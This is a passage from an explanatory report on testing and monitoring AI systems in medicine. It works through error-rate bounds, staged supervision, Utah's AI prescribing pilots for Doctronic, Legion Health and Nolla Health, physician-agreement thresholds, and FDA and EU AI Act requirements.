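| Serious | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Staff miss 12 serious errors. Someone who knew only that 20% of the 100 errors are serious and that staff miss 20% of errors would expect them to miss 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2).

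The share of errors that staff miss can also change when the model does, because people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. If a better model halved the confident-error rate to 0.5%, but staff then missed half the errors instead of a fifth, uncaught errors would rise from 20 to 25.

### Comparing the system with the alternative

Twenty uncaught errors a month may be better or worse than what the hospital has now. Suppose these are the error rates for three ways of answering the same questions, and that the errors are equally severe:

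| Who answers | Confident errors | Not caught | Uncaught errors per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 0.4% | 25% | 10 |
| AI system | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Nurse with a reference book | 3% | 20% | 60 |

The system is worse than a pharmacist and better than the book. If pharmacists have time for only half of the questions and nurses look up the rest, the hospital has 5 + 30 = 35 uncaught errors. Giving every question to the system would reduce that to 20, and giving it only the nurses' half would reduce it to 15.

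For some people, the alternative to an AI system is no help at all. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, makes this argument in the proposal attached to the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The same system could therefore help a patient with no doctor nearby and slightly increase the risk for one whose doctor would have renewed the prescription the same day.

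### Setting the scope and the error limit

Like the law firm, the hospital first writes down the scope of use. For example, the scope might be nurses asking about 150 named drugs for adult inpatients, with one version of the model and one prompt. Results from outside that scope don't count as evidence.

Next, the hospital sets an acceptance criterion, an error limit fixed before testing. It can calculate this limit from the harm it will tolerate. If it will tolerate 10 uncaught errors a month and staff miss 20% of errors, the system may make at most 50 confident errors in 10,000 monthly uses, or 0.5%. By the zero-error bound, the hospital would need 598 test cases without a confident error to support that limit.

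A limit on serious errors is much harder to support. If the hospital tolerates one serious uncaught error a month and staff miss 60% of them, the limit is 1 / (10,000 × 0.6), or one in 6,000 uses. Supporting it would take about 18,000 error-free cases, more than most hospitals could write and grade. Catching more errors would help more than adding test cases. If dose-limit software caught 95% of serious errors, the limit would rise to one in 500, and about 1,500 error-free cases would be enough. The hospital could also exclude the most dangerous drugs from the system's use.

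### Testing before anyone relies on the answers

Evidence should come in order of increasing risk to patients, so the next stage is an offline test on a representative sample of past questions. This test can show that the system makes too many errors before those errors affect anyone. Doctronic supported its proposal with a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits. That is useful evidence about urgent care, but Doctronic wanted permission to renew long-term prescriptions, and treating a sore throat doesn't show whether the system can detect when someone should no longer take a diabetes drug.

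As in legal research, the hospital also needs a separate set of rare, severe cases, including questions the system must refuse. These cases can reveal dangerous errors, for example in patients with kidney failure, that an ordinary sample would probably miss.

In silent running, the system answers real questions as they arrive, but staff don't see its answers. The hospital compares their decisions with the system's. This can expose problems that a prepared test misses, such as incomplete records, outages, and questions nobody thought to include. It also gives a fairer comparison, because the pharmacist decides without knowing what the system recommended. Silent running can't show how nurses would phrase their questions to the system or respond to its answers.

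### Supervised use and monitoring

Supervised use shows what people do with the answers. A pharmacist approves each answer before a nurse acts on it, and the hospital records every correction. The hospital can estimate how many errors its staff miss by planting errors in practice cases about invented patients. Supervised use can also show whether patients benefit. The Kenyan trial of a clinical assistant showed that better advice doesn't guarantee that they will.

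Monitoring continues after the pharmacist stops approving every answer. Only this stage covers enough patients to reveal very rare harms and enough time to reveal slow ones. The hospital should write the conditions for withdrawal in advance. Suppose it grades 300 random answers a month and returns to full supervision if five or more are confident errors. A system exactly at the 0.5% limit would have a less than 2% chance of triggering this in any month, and about a 20% chance over a year. If the error rate rose to 2%, one month's sample would trigger it about 70% of the time. A single serious injury should trigger a review, whatever the sample shows.

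### When the evidence goes out of date

All this evidence applies to one version of a system and one group of users. A new model, prompt or document search can change the answers even if the product's name stays the same. Doctronic's proposal describes "continuous system optimization", in which clinical outcomes feed back into training. The system that later renews prescriptions may therefore differ from the one physicians check in the first few hundred cases.

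After an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same questions and have pharmacists grade only the answers that changed. If 30 of 1,000 answers differ, this takes much less work than a full test. The hospital should also rerun the rare, severe cases and add some new questions, since a developer may have tuned the system to the old questions. If the new version makes more serious errors or performs new tasks, the hospital should return it to supervised use.

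A change of users can matter as much as a change of model. Results from testing with nurses wouldn't justify giving the system to patients, who leave out symptoms and misread advice, as the British study of chatbot users found. The evidence can also become outdated without any deliberate change, for example when a new drug comes into use or the ward starts treating sicker patients.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

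Utah approves AI systems in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Pilots begin under supervision and move out of it when the evidence supports doing so, rather than on a set schedule.

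The table compares three of the pilots. Doctronic and Legion Health renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, while Nolla Health decides on new ones.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Nearly 200 common drugs | Psychiatric maintenance drugs | Acne treatments for the skin |
| Physicians approve first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
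| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th case |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the second stage ends with the first 500 prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes that stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean 600 in total. According to the state's FAQ, two physicians must approve each early prescription, and the later check is a monthly sample of at least 10%.

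### What Nolla's first 500 cases could show

Nolla's system examines photographs of an adult's face, asks about medical history, and chooses from a list of approved treatments. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the serious-error rate would be about 3%. With none in 500, it would be about 0.6%, or 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients. That may be tolerable for creams, since patients can usually stop using one that irritates their skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

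These bounds assume that the physicians recognise every serious error and that the early patients resemble later ones. They also apply to all patients combined. If 50 of the 500 had dark skin, on which inflammation can be harder to see, the upper bound on the serious error rate for that group would be 5.8% even if the system made no serious errors.

Nolla's hard stops are rules that exclude certain patients, including minors, people with severe acne, and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. How strict it is to require zero missed hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 15 should have, a system that misses 18% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Invented test patients could provide hundreds more cases without risk to anyone.

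A physician reading a prescription also can't detect harm that appears weeks later or a pregnancy the patient didn't mention. The later samples will miss most rare errors. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and physicians review 10%. About 12 such errors would occur in a year, with a 30% chance that the sample contained none of them. Reports from patients and pharmacists would be the main way to find such errors. The state requires a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians must again approve every prescription.

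### What agreement with physicians measures

The pass marks for Legion and Nolla are based on how often physicians agree with the system, which is easier to measure than harm. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Legion must exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, then 99% in the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. The second allows at most nine, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6%.

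When a clinician disagrees with a system, the difference may be trivial or deadly, and when they agree, both may have made the same mistake. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. To judge the disagreements, the state would need to know whether the system chose a slightly stronger cream than the clinician would have or treated a skin cancer as acne.

Physicians also disagree with each other, which limits how much agreement with a system we should expect. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, early reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed among themselves, which is encouraging. But if two physicians independently agree on 95% of cases, a system that agrees with one of them 99% of the time may be benefiting from that physician's tendency to accept its recommendations. Running the system silently, so that physicians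 decide without seeing its output, would avoid this problem.

Doctronic has reported a risk rating for each of its disagreements. A status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page states that, after about three months, these ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk and nobody had reported a serious incident. But physicians were still approving every renewal. If the system made errors in 1% of cases and physicians caught 80% of them, only 0.5 of the expected 2.5 errors in the first 250 cases would reach patients. In the next 1,000 cases, which physicians review afterwards, all 10 expected errors would reach a pharmacy. The absence of harm in the first phase is therefore weak evidence about the second. The number of errors physicians corrected would be much more informative.

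### A pooled test of nearly 200 drugs

Doctronic's original agreement let the pilot advance after 250 patients in total, little more than one per drug on its list. That list includes vitamin C and the blood thinner apixaban. If ten of the 250 renewals had been for blood thinners and the system had decided all ten correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for those drugs would still have been 26%, however well it handled the other 240.

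The state has since clearly improved the rule by adopting per-domain evaluation. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. With no errors among them, those 250 prescriptions support an upper limit of 1.2% on the group's error rate.

A group of drugs can still include a dangerous one. The original list put flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, in the same class as common cholesterol drugs. Hundreds of correct cholesterol renewals would be little evidence that the system could renew flecainide safely. The state removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a headache drug. Excluding a drug that few patients take is often more practical than testing the system on it.

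### Approval for limited conditions

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A system can be approved for those conditions without evidence that it drives safely everywhere. In 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer a system that drives without constant human supervision on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour. The permit excluded heavy rain and fog.

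Nolla's permission has the same structure. It covers only adults with mild or moderate acne and no listed health risk, and the system may prescribe only certain creams. When a patient falls outside these limits, the system must stop and pass the case to a person, just as a car must hand control to the driver or stop safely.

An approval like this works only if the system can detect when it has left its domain. A car can detect darkness and measure its speed. A prescribing system often has to rely on what patients report, and they may not know that they are pregnant or that another drug matters. The boundary is even less clear for open-ended questions. A nurse might ask about nausea without mentioning that it started after a new drug, so a filter might not classify the question as one about medication. A hospital should therefore test both how well the system performs within its domain and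 whether it detects questions that only appear to belong there.

### What US and EU rules require

State approval doesn't settle whether a product meets federal law, since Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether its system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical harm.

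US and EU rules both tie evidence to a stated purpose:

| | FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Describe the patients, users and setting | State the intended purpose in the instructions |
| Subgroups | Report results by groups such as age, sex and race | Give results for specific groups where appropriate |
| Accuracy | Report results with confidence intervals | Declare accuracy and how the provider measured it |
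| After release | Plan how to monitor performance | Monitor the system throughout its life |

Neither sets a minimum accuracy for all systems. The EU Act comes closest to requiring an acceptance criterion, because providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. A provider could still choose a lenient threshold, so a hospital has to compare the declared accuracy with its own minimum.

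Unlike the EU AI Act, FDA guidance is not legally binding. Developers must comply with the law behind the guidance, but they may do so in another way. The EU Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems apply later. The adopted text applies them to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. The EU's existing medical-device rules apply in the meantime.

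US law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the developer can then make changes that follow the plan without a new application. The EU Act requires a new assessment for a substantial modification.

### Evidence for every setting, or broad approval with monitoring

The case for requiring evidence first is that monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory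 Mitigation*, 2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address later phases, when the reviews become less frequent.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, raised that objection, warning that such pilots make human review occasional rather than continuous. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* summarises a *JAMA Health Forum* analysis that found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot but limited pre-launch evidence, and recommended independent evaluation. Utah now plans to have approved outside evaluators examine new proposals.

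Supporters of broad approval can reply that testing every setting is impossible. To support a 1% error limit for each of 200 drugs, evaluators would need 299 error-free cases per drug, or about 60,000 in all, even without dividing patients by age or illness. Meanwhile, up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care, according to the state's fact sheet on Legion. But the state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilots improve access or health, so the harm from delaying them is uncertain too.

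Whether to launch an AI system now or test it first depends partly on how likely it is to be good and how quickly a bad one could be stopped. Suppose lapses in medication harm 20 patients a month, and a good system would reduce this to 5 while a bad one would raise it to 40. Delaying launch by six months for testing would lead to 90 avoidable harms if the system is good (15 × 6) and prevent 120 if it is bad (20 × 6). Launching immediately is therefore better on average only if the chance that the system is good exceeds 57%. If monitoring could detect and stop a bad system within a month, launching early would risk only 20 extra harms, and would be better on average if that chance exceeded 18%.

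Doctors' licences are a precedent for broad approval, since they let doctors treat many conditions without a separate test for each. One long-term approach in Utah's slides would give AI systems something similar, with FDA-evaluated training, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. But good examination results are weaker evidence for a model than for a doctor with broad training. A model's errors can also spread further, because it can repeat a mistake about a drug for every patient in the state on the same day, while a doctor's mistake harms only that doctor's patients.

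Monitoring after launch can replace some pre-launch evidence when harm appears quickly and is reversible, as with a rash from an acne cream. It is a poor substitute when harm takes years to appear. For example, a patient who stays on an outdated blood-pressure drug may feel well throughout a 12-month pilot and have a stroke after it ends.
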